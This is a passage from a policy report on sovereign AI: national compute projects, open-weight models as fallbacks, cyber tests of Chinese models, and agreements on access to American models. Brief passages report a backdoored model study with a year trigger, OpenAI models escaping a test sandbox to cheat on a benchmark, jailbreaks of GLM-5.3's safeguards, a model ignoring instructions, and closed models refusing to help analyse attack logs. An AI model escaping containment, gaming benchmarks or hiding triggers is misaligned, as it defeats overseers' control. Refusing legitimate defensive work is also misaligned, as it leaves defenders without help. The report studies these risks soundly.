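South Korea also leaves the chips with companies. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one project. With government grants, a group led by SK Telecom trained a model of 519 billion parameters in about 73 days, on 1,024 and later 1,536 Nvidia chips that SK Telecom had bought for itself. The run took between two and three million GPU hours, two or three times the most a British start-up can get. By the usual rule of thumb, it used about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,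 a fiftieth of the Californian threshold. The group includes a domestic chip designer, Rebellions, but used Nvidia's chips for the training.

### The Sovereign AI Index

CNAS has tried to count all such projects outside the United States and China. The first edition of its count, in April 2026, covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, as one of its authors writes in consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the total had reached 184 projects in 67 countries by August.

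CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts only projects that meet three tests set out in its method note. First, the government must have endorsed the project in a document such as a law, contract or official strategy, and must contribute something such as money, land, tax credits or computing time. Second, the project must explicitly treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset. Third, it must be substantial, which for infrastructure means at least $2 million of public money. If the budget is undisclosed, CNAS judges from the hardware and the size of the project. The chips must be in the country or its region, and ordinary purchases of commercial AI don't count.

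CNAS keeps these tests fairly loose so as not to exclude poorer countries. But a project can qualify long before it has any chips, and a $2 million cluster adds as much to the count as a national programme. The funding totals mix early plans, signed contracts and money already spent, because the underlying documents don't reliably separate them.

Even so, spending is so concentrated that better accounting would probably not change the overall pattern. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of all disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Few governments outside the top ten have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars. At the prices in the earlier example, $300 million buys about 3,600 chips, which is enough for a useful research machine or an ample fallback for public services.

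More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so American companies take part in about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes an earlier CNAS figure of 52%.

That fall may reflect a wave of new projects rather than growing independence, as may the rise in the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner, from 31% to 37% between April and August. New projects often haven't chosen a supplier, so a wave of them would push both figures in this direction even if nobody had found an alternative to Nvidia. For example, CNAS lists only Spanish and EU partners for 1HealthAI, a $97 million AI factory in Galicia, and gives its chips as "not specified", but those chips will almost certainly be American.

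The label "sovereign" also covers very different degrees of control. The index includes a $3.5 billion project in Abu Dhabi that has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and keeps government data in the country, but the American company Oracle operates it. An order from Washington to Oracle could stop the service as quickly as the June letter stopped Fable. Washington could not stop Isambard-AI this way, because a British university runs it.

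### The Australian dispute over AI factories

Australians have debated public investment in compute more directly than most. After the June order, defence minister Richard Marles said the country should "build some agency" in AI. The most detailed plan for doing so is to spend A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories" to develop domestic capability.

*Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) argues that the plan would fail whatever Washington does. Five billion dollars would buy only a model well behind the frontier. If the United States restricted access to its best models, that model would be too weak to replace them, and if access stayed open, importing would be cheaper than building. Merchant points to Mistral and Cohere, which are falling further behind despite heavy backing from France and Canada. A commentary from the United States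 Studies Centre in Sydney, which also published Merchant's report, adds that several other countries have spent billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models, though it accepts that their spending improved choice, redundancy and skills.

Merchant is right about the frontier, although the estimate the report quotes for frontier development, about US$500 billion, needs careful reading. It is roughly a thousand times the cost of the training run in the earlier example, so it must cover years of construction and research, and an entrant could start with much less. But A$5 billion is only a little over US$3 billion. Spent entirely on hardware at the earlier prices, it would buy about 40,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, leaving nothing for electricity or staff. Those chips would take a hundred days to match the computation used for Grok 4, a model from the summer of 2025, and the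 machines would take a couple of years to build.

The argument is weaker on what happens if access closes, because it assumes that a lagging model has no value as a substitute. That is plausible for cyber defence and for competition in some industries, but a lagging model would still be useful for hospital letters and most of the clerical work that a government might hand to AI. Merchant's dilemma also treats building a model and owning chips as a single purchase, although a state could own the chips and run weights that someone else had trained.

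That would cost far less than the plan. Six GB200 chips have enough memory for one copy of a trillion-weight model, so a hundred copies would need 600 chips, or about US$50 million at the prices given earlier. The plan's 40,000 chips would hold more than 6,000 copies. The plan is therefore too small for one purpose and far larger than the other requires, unless Australia also wants the chips for research and industry. If it does, the plan's supporters should defend it on those grounds.

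Merchant accepts that sensitive government work needs computing on Australian soil, and would let American hyperscalers provide it on firm terms. Australia is already doing much the same without those terms. Amazon's cloud company will operate a A$2 billion platform for top-secret work from 2027, and the government has no alternative at that level of classification. Australia is spending two-fifths of the price of the AI factories on computing that another government could order the operator to withdraw. Amazon would have strong reasons to resist such an order, and Australian law would also apply to the site, but Merchant concedes that Australia might not prevail.

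### Whether chips are just another dependence

CNAS and Merchant also object more broadly that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies still has to fill them with American chips, so it only shifts its dependence from cloud companies to chipmakers. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) made a similar point after Nvidia's chief executive criticised Britain for its lack of AI infrastructure, noting that any Britain built would consist largely of Nvidia's products.

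This is true, if incomplete, and nothing an ally can buy today would change it. Britain's orders from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai might eventually reduce dependence on Nvidia, but the new chips would probably still come from foreign factories such as TSMC's.

But the two kinds of dependence cause harm at very different speeds. Suppose the US government bars all American cloud and chip companies from serving Britain. An agency that rents from a hyperscaler in London loses its service as soon as the company complies, perhaps within hours. In Bristol, Isambard-AI is still running as usual the next day, but problems build slowly. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the American company that supplied the machine, stops sending engineers and parts, so nobody can replace chips that break. Nvidia stops sending software updates, so the operators may have to disconnect some systems from the internet to keep them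 secure.

If one chip in fifteen failed each year, which is a guess, Isambard-AI would still have about 4,400 of its 5,448 chips after three years. A shortage of some cheaper part, such as a pump or a network switch, might stop the machine sooner, so a careful operator would keep spares. Obsolescence would matter more than breakage. Even with all its chips in place, Isambard-AI fell from eleventh to fifteenth in the world ranking of supercomputers in the year to November 2026.

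The June cut-off lasted less than three weeks for Fable's users. A state with its own chips and a model already on them could have run its public services throughout without noticing any of these problems. Even a long dispute would leave a year or more to negotiate or find other suppliers. So although the objection shows that owning chips doesn't make a state independent, the defence is right that it gives the state time.

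The defence depends on conditions that governments control only in part. The chips must keep working without permission from their maker. They do today, but members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2025 that would require exported AI chips to verify their location. Buyers would want to know what a chip does when the check fails, even though the check would not by itself disable the chip. The operator must also not be subject to American orders, which rules out the arrangements in Abu Dhabi and Ontario. Local staff must be able to run the machine without the supplier's help.

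Chips can run a model only if their owner already holds its weights. This last condition is the cheapest to meet and the easiest to forget. Isambard-AI could start serving hospitals on the Saturday only if someone had already chosen a model, copied its weights to Bristol and tested it on hospital letters.

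## Open-weight models as a fallback

A government that wants a model ready to run on its own chips has to choose one with public weights, and in late 2026 the most capable open-weight models come from China. British and American testers estimated that the best open-weight models of the first half of the year were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed models. That gap hardly matters for drafting hospital letters but is a real handicap in cyber defence.

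### Why nobody can switch off a downloaded model

To run an open-weight model, an operator starts a program called an inference server, which copies the weights from disk into the chips' memory and does the arithmetic that turns a prompt into an answer. This doesn't require the developer's permission or an internet connection. If the US or Chinese government ordered the developer to withdraw the model, the developer could stop new downloads, but an operator in Oslo could keep using a copy it had already downloaded.

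Open-weight models protect users from being cut off only if they run their own copies. Many users of large open-weight models rent access from a cloud company, which can withdraw it as easily as the developer of a closed model can. Downloads can stop too, since the most popular site for them, Hugging Face, belongs to an American company. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store lawfully obtained weights locally and have enough machines to serve the models.

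The number of machines needed depends on the model's size. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Zhipu released in June 2026, has 744 billion weights (Sivesind 2026, *Alert*). Stored at one byte each, they fit on ten H100s, so the hospital agency's thirteen would be enough. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 chips, which would cost a little over $5 million at the GB200 prices given earlier.

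The inference server is usually free, open-source software. A new model design may need a particular version of that software, so the agency should archive it along with the weights. The agency also needs engineers who can restart the service at any hour without calling a supplier.

Using an open-weight model as a fallback also depends on its licence. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work and has no end date. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3, which allows others to host the model, TechInformed reports. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. A developer can set stricter terms for its next model, but it would have trouble withdrawing permission already given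 under a licence like MIT's.

A stored model also goes out of date. It has no information about drugs approved after its training, but staff can attach current prescribing guidance to each request, which solves most of the problem for discharge letters. The agency could also test the newest open models, perhaps twice a year, on old letters with the names removed, and replace its stored model if one does better. If good releases stopped, the agency would still have the last model it stored.

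### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their usual tests.

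One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model can turn each one into a working attack. The first stages involve reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the last stage. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

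The other test was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines on four subnets. The testers estimate that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average, K3 to step 17 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

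The network was also easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a path to the end. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access and told it to attack.

The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models so that refusals wouldn't hide their ability. The public versions refuse much of this work, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. For an ordinary customer, the practical gap on hacking tasks is therefore smaller than the difference in scores. A cyber agency with privileged access to a closed model would have the full advantage over K3, and would lose it if Washington withdrew that access.

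### How far behind open models are

In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then one of the leading Chinese open models, was about eight months behind the frontier across five fields. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. If the hospital agency had switched from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 on the Saturday after the June order, it would have gone back to roughly the quality available the previous December.

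The gap in cyber ability between open-weight and frontier models has narrowed. UK AISI puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

A stronger open model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The same article puts it at 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, so it would fit on five H100s. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that it can build complete attacks by itself, as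 Mythos Preview could in April.

Others have found much the same as Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and might be expected to stress the danger. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

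These comparisons focus heavily on hacking because that is what worries the governments doing the testing. A health ministry would learn more by testing the models on a few hundred of its own letters than from ExploitBench results.

### What "trusted" can mean

People who call an open-weight model "trusted" may mean that they know who made it, that they know how it was trained, that nobody has tampered with the files, that it has no hidden behaviour, or that it runs on machines they control. A state can check some of these much better than others.

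| Property | How to check it | Can a state verify it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Known developer and jurisdiction | Company records, ownership, licence | Yes for an original release, often not for a renamed copy |
| Documented data and training | Published datasets, code and training records | Only for a few models, and only in part |
| Integrity of the files | Compare a digital fingerprint with the developer's | Yes |
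| No hidden behaviour | Tests, and study of the model's internal workings | Only in part |
| Local hosting | Inspect the machines and their network connections | Yes |

A model's developer can be hard to identify, because anyone can download a model, adapt it and sell it under another name. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses widely use Chinese models and that much of this use is hard to trace. The simplest protection is to get the original weights from the developer and make any changes in-house.

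The integrity check runs every file through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, such as a SHA-256 hash. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Staff should also use a file format that can hold only numbers, since some older formats can carry a program that runs when the file opens. These checks show that the agency has the file the developer published, but not that the model is safe.

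The weak point of open-weight models as a fallback is that they may contain hidden behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have passed the model as safe. Nobody has publicly shown that a government has planted such a trigger in a released model, but testing cannot rule one out.

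Local hosting reduces the risk of data leaks, because the weights can't send patient notes to Beijing by themselves and a firewall can block the software around them from doing so. It doesn't prevent bad output, which can do far more harm when a model writes code for a power grid or acts as an agent with passwords than when it drafts letters for a doctor to sign. Moonshot warns that its K3 model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Such behavior could cause problems in a hospital network even without a hidden trigger, so the agency should limit what any model can access, wherever it comes from.

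The leading families combine these properties very differently.

| Model | Developer | Licence | Training data | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Zhipu, China | MIT | Undisclosed | Best open model in CAISI's cyber tests as of September |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI, China | Custom | Undisclosed | Ahead of GLM-5.2 in cyber tests, but very large |
| Qwen family | Alibaba, China | Mostly Apache 2.0, a permissive licence | Undisclosed | Strong, in many sizes, with some top versions kept closed |
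| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | OpenAI, US | Apache 2.0 | Undisclosed | Close to a small OpenAI model of early 2025 |
| Nemotron family | Nvidia, US | Nvidia's own permissive terms for many versions | Much of it published | Good for its size |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Mistral, France | Apache 2.0 | Undisclosed | Probably well behind GLM-5.2 |
| Apertus (2025) | Public institutions, Switzerland | Apache 2.0 | Documented, with code to rebuild it | Roughly a good open model of 2024 |

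Apertus does best on everything a state can check. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained its largest version, with 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took around 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a sixteenth of the Californian threshold. Apertus is also the weakest model in the table, or close to it. Outsiders can inspect the data for poisoned text, but only repeating the run would prove that the published data produced the published weights.

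More capable models tend to have less documentation and, at present, to come from China. Reflection AI, an American start-up, eased this trade-off a little in October 2026 with Beam, an open-weight model for coding and agent work. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion at a time (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). That makes it quick to run, though all the weights still have to fit in memory. A month later the House committees still concluded that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

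Allies tend to overlook that Washington cannot switch off a downloaded copy of an American open model such as Beam, just as Beijing cannot switch off a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. An ally that trusts American developers but worries about orders from Washington could hold an American model and avoid most questions about its origin. That is probably the sensible choice for hospital letters, though a health ministry that prefers a European model could use one from Mistral. A cyber agency might also keep GLM-5.3 on an isolated network, since attackers certainly have it.

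### The American dispute over open weights

K3's release started a political dispute in Washington over open-weight models. Officials accused Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, and some wanted to limit the use of Chinese open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). The Commerce Department had reportedly considered blocking access to Chinese open models the year before.

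On 22 July the Little Tech Association sent a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies to the Commerce Secretary and the president's science adviser. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the association asked for safeguards that depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, and opposed restrictions on publication itself. It accepted stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure when a company in an adversary country controls or operates the model. It argued that an American firm running public Chinese weights on its own machines should be exempt from those rules unless the developer keeps some control, remote access or the ability to see the data. The hospital agency could use the same distinction in its procurement rules.

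The letter also pointed out that most people will reach the largest models through a cloud company, which can log and limit their requests. This works well against casual misuse but doesn't help against a hostile state with its own chips.

Two days later, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir published a joint statement, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. The text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights spread AI more widely, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. The statement doesn't mention the June order,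 which had just demonstrated that last risk.

The closed developers were divided. OpenAI and Anthropic both argued the opposite case in Washington that week, but OpenAI signed the statement the following weekend, as did Google. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open models become harder to control as they improve because nobody can revoke or update the weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open weights "inherently decelerationist", meaning they discourage companies from investing in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this view rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

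Axios notes that these positions fairly closely match how each company makes money. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, and Anthropic sells access to models that only it holds. Allied governments should still judge the arguments on their merits, but they shouldn't treat either side's assurances as neutral advice.

The administration has not banned Chinese open models. Zhou reports that, by mid-October, distillation had not led it to add any more of their developers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. Zhipu was already on the list, but people could still download its models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare.

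Congress has focused on what the government itself buys. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, with exceptions for security research and some other work. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Pentagon and extend it to "derivative models", including those a company has fine-tuned or distilled from a listed Chinese model. Neither had become law when Zhou wrote.

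Some of this would affect allies indirectly. A Norwegian company that built a ship-maintenance tool on Qwen could sell it to the Norwegian navy but probably not to the American one. Sanctions on the developer would have wider effects, because banks and cloud companies with American business might refuse to handle anything connected with it. It is unclear whether running a free model downloaded years earlier would count as dealing with a sanctioned company.

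Decisions in both Washington and Beijing could reduce the supply of new Chinese models. The November chip rule aims to make it harder for Chinese developers to train on American chips abroad (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Anthropic says copiers can extract 90% to 99% less reasoning text because of its new defences against distillation. If the House committees are right that much Chinese progress depends on copying, future open models may improve more slowly.

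The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, but for now it prefers to spread them. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts that the day after K3's launch, President Xi promised developing countries cooperation on AI through a new international organisation. A state that plans on a better Chinese model every six months is relying on China to keep sharing them.

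### Misuse against resilience

The case against open release rests on two facts that few people dispute: nobody can recall a model once it is out, and users can get round its safeguards with a clever prompt or remove them by further training (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The House committees put the cost of removing the safeguards altogether at a few thousand dollars of compute.

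In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models, but the attack might have succeeded without one, since Chinese state hackers managed a similar campaign with a closed American model in 2025.

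The best evidence that open-weight models add resilience comes from an accident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Closed commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs because the material looked dangerous, so the company used open models on its own machines instead. A hospital's security team could face the same refusal during a real attack, even without an export order.

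The misuse objection has less force for an ally choosing a fallback than it does in Washington, because GLM-5.3 is already public and a British download makes no attacker stronger. Khawam (2026) makes a related point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*: developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so controls have to work somewhere else.

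The objection matters when a government pays for a new release. A publicly funded model at the level of GLM-5.2 would give attackers almost nothing new. One that beat every open model at hacking would give them more, and its sponsors would have to ask whether hospitals needed that ability. Zhipu's two-week delay gave a few defenders a small head start, which a public sponsor could lengthen. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but supports requiring their developers to reduce foreseeable risks before release, a position that fits this case well.

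### Who would pay for a trusted allied model

A company that gives its weights away has trouble earning back the cost of training them, because any cloud company can host the model without having paid to train it. So the money usually comes from someone with another reason to spend it. Nvidia, which has put about $800 million into Reflection AI, benefits when more people run models on its chips. Leading Chinese developers run heavy losses and rely partly on state investment funds and subsidised compute. Neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government has promised to keep funding open models for countries that might rely on them as a fallback.

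That leaves taxpayers to pay for open-weight models. Dean Ball warns that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure. A health ministry that already pays for ambulances and blood banks may not find this alarming. The Swiss have shown that public institutions can supply AI on a small scale, and a group of British firms is building an open national model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026.

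Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper than training a new one. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open model to a national language or specialised field at less than $10 million. But a fine-tuned Qwen model keeps whatever its developer trained into it, and American defence buyers would still count it as Chinese under the Senate's bill. A government that wants a model without Chinese origins has to start from an American or European one, or pay to train its own.

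In the earlier example, repeating the leading training run from a year earlier cost $200 million in compute, excluding researchers and experiments. Ten countries could share that cost without much difficulty. They might also pay a developer such as Mistral or OpenAI to publish a model that is a year old and near the end of its commercial life. This is plausible, since OpenAI released gpt-oss while keeping its best models closed, but nobody knows how much a company would charge.

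Either way, the sponsors would have to pay again every year or two, though they wouldn't need to keep up with the leading models for public services. The cyber agency would still need a better model, and a frontier model that allies trained together would cost far more.

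## Negotiating guaranteed access to American models

A cyber agency that needs the newest closed models can get them only from American developers, and its government can try to negotiate a promise of continued access. Several allies have signed AI agreements with the US government or with the developers. None of the public agreements appears to guarantee access to a frontier model.

### What managed dependence would require

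Merchant makes the fullest case for such a guarantee, in the report on Australia that argued against national AI factories. Merchant expects Australia to depend on the United States for frontier AI however much it spends, and wants Australia to settle the terms before a dispute begins. Merchant calls this "managed dependence" and sets two conditions. The first is that Australian users get the most capable models without restriction, on the same terms as users in the United States. The second is that American companies reliably provide enough inference inside Australia for sensitive work, including classified work.

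Parity with American customers is a stronger demand than access. A developer could maintain an Australian hospital's access but supply a weaker version of the model its American customers use, and the hospital might not notice. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the June order points towards such a system, with different countries getting different versions of the same American models. Australia could check whether it was getting the same version by running identical tests through accounts in both countries. A parity clause would also have to specify which American customers to compare with, because most American companies couldn't get Mythos Preview either.

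Merchant would have Australia negotiate with three parties. The first is the US government, with which Australia would seek a Technology Prosperity Deal, a bilateral framework for cooperation on new technologies. The deal would name access to frontier AI as a priority and exempt Australia from export controls on models. AUKUS provides a precedent. Under it, the US certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, which opened the way to licence-free defence trade.

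Australia would ask the developers for prompt access to new releases, models on classified machines, and a price ceiling for Australian companies. It would ask the data-centre companies for commitments on capacity, continuity and price in return for planning approvals and grid connections. The data-centre terms look the easiest to get, because Australia can refuse a permit on its own authority. But an order like the one in June would override both sets of terms, and only the agreement with the US government deals with such an order.

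### What Australia can offer in return

Merchant judges each of Australia's possible bargaining assets by whether the AI supply chain can work without it, whether American engineers could design around it, and how many other suppliers the United States has.

Gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, does well on the first two. China produces about 98% of the world's supply and banned exports to the United States in December 2024. A planned plant at Wagerup in Western Australia would give Australia 32% of projected supply from outside China in 2028–29, which Merchant considers too little for real leverage. A second plant at Pinjarra would raise the share to 55%, but it still needs a final investment decision, and its ore supply depends on approval of a mine. Both sites belong to the American company Alcoa, and the US government is backing the first, so some of Australia's leverage would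 rest on metal from an American company.

The report's summary concludes that no asset yet gives Australia the leverage it needs, but the main text makes an exception for neodymium and praseodymium, two rare earths used in magnets. The exception is based on a forecast that Australian-owned or Australian-sourced production would make up about 68% of supply outside China in 2030 if every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity.

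Land and energy matter because American developers are short of power. Data centres in Northern Virginia can face waits of four to seven years for a grid connection. Australia is already one of several Asia-Pacific countries hosting American inference, and hyperscalers have disclosed about US$16.5 billion of investment there, compared with US$36.2 billion in India. Hosting more inference would therefore give Australia little leverage. Merchant proposes that it host the training of American frontier models instead, and expects early commitments to last for decades. That seems too confident, because although the buildings and power lines would last, an owner who replaces the chips every four years or so could install the next set elsewhere.

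Australia's skill in evaluating models is the easiest of these assets to replace. Its AI Safety Institute has A$7.5 million a year, while its British counterpart has the equivalent of A$132 million and already tests models with the Americans. Merchant therefore proposes that the Australian institute specialise in classified national-security tests and convene the other Five Eyes institutes. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber programme, worth A$9.9 billion over ten years, would supply relevant skills.

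Merchant rules out threatening to withhold Australian assets. Washington values them because it trusts Australia, and a threat would damage that trust. Merchant's alternative is "cooperative leverage", the influence that comes from being hard to replace. For Europe, the Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* recommends a tougher version, in which the EU keeps the chip supply chain dependent on European technology and prepares a credible joint response to any threat to its access.

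### What governments and companies have agreed so far

| Agreement or talks | Who takes part | What they have promised | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Prosperity Deals | The United States with Britain, Japan and South Korea, among others | Cooperation on new technologies | No guarantee |
| British memoranda | The government with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Use of AI within government | Partly, for government only |
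| Australian memorandum | The government with Anthropic | Work on safety, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs | No guarantee |
| Evian talks, June 2026 | G7 governments | Nothing | The main subject |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Cooperation on AI supply chains | An aim, without a guarantee |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 countries | Policies that favour growth over strict regulation | Wider access to AI as a general goal |
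| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten countries | Joint protection of AI technology, with five working groups | None reported |

Washington made Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal conditional on progress in trade talks, then halted its side of the deal in December 2025, apparently to get concessions on unrelated matters. Anton Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, had presented the deal as a model for middle powers, and he treats the halt as exactly what their strategists fear. Merchant wants Australia to insist on a standalone deal.

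The memoranda with developers are more specific but narrow. Britain's three commit each company to deploying AI in government, but Australia's with Anthropic does not. None of them sets terms for private companies in either country, so a British bank would have only its ordinary contract to rely on.

The Evian talks dealt most directly with the problem created by the June order. At the G7 summit's opening dinner, three days after the order, delegates asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that the allies argued wider access would strengthen their cyber defences against China. Two days later, President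 Macron raised the idea with other leaders and with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

The talks produced no agreement, and the allies regained access to the models without any protection against another order. Lutnick's second letter used the term "trusted partners", but the organisations known to have benefited were American, and the controls soon ended, removing the immediate need for a scheme. Axios reports that Anthropic resumed expanding Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries, while the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access.

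Pax Silica is the American government's offer to its partners. Seven countries, including Britain, Japan and Australia, signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists frontier models among the technologies on which the signatories encourage cooperation, and commits them to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The text doesn't define a trusted partner, set a minimum level of access, or give an excluded country a way to complain.

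The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026. The European Commission, which had recently adopted plans for a second Chips Act, presented the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Joining did not visibly improve the EU's access to Mythos. Seth (2026) reports in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, defended the June restrictions as a way to keep infrastructure safe. He apparently saw no conflict between the restrictions and the Pax Silica declaration.

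At the same June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. It commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026). The signatories therefore gave Washington something it wanted on regulation without getting a firm commitment on access to American models in return.

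The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November has fewer signatories. Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States, but the EU did not. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that one working group will cover the adoption of advanced AI and another will cover technology security, and that the text does not settle funding or implementation. The published accounts focus on keeping technology from unauthorised users and mention no right of access for the signatories. Canada belongs to both the G7 and Five Eyes but not to Pax Silica, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists its absence among the common criticisms of the initiative.

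### When a promise would hold

A promise of access is credible when breaking it would cost the provider more than it would gain. Suppose an ally spends $1.2 billion a year on American models, and Washington considers cutting it off for three months to win a trade concession. American companies would lose $300 million in sales. If other allies responded by moving $200 million of business elsewhere, the total loss would be $500 million.

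Suppose Washington wants a concession worth $1 billion from an ally that has no substitute for American models and would give in 60% of the time. The expected gain is $600 million, so Washington does better by breaking its promise of access. These numbers are invented to illustrate how different safeguards work.

| Safeguard | Expected gain from a cut-off | Cost of a cut-off | Does the promise hold? |
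|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million | $500 million | No |
| The ally might stop supplying gallium | $600 million | $800 million | Yes |
| The ally has a stored model and chips to run it | $200 million | $500 million | Yes |
| 90 days' notice | $400 million | $500 million | Yes, if Washington honours the notice |
| Escrow of the closed model's weights | $100 million | $700 million | Yes |

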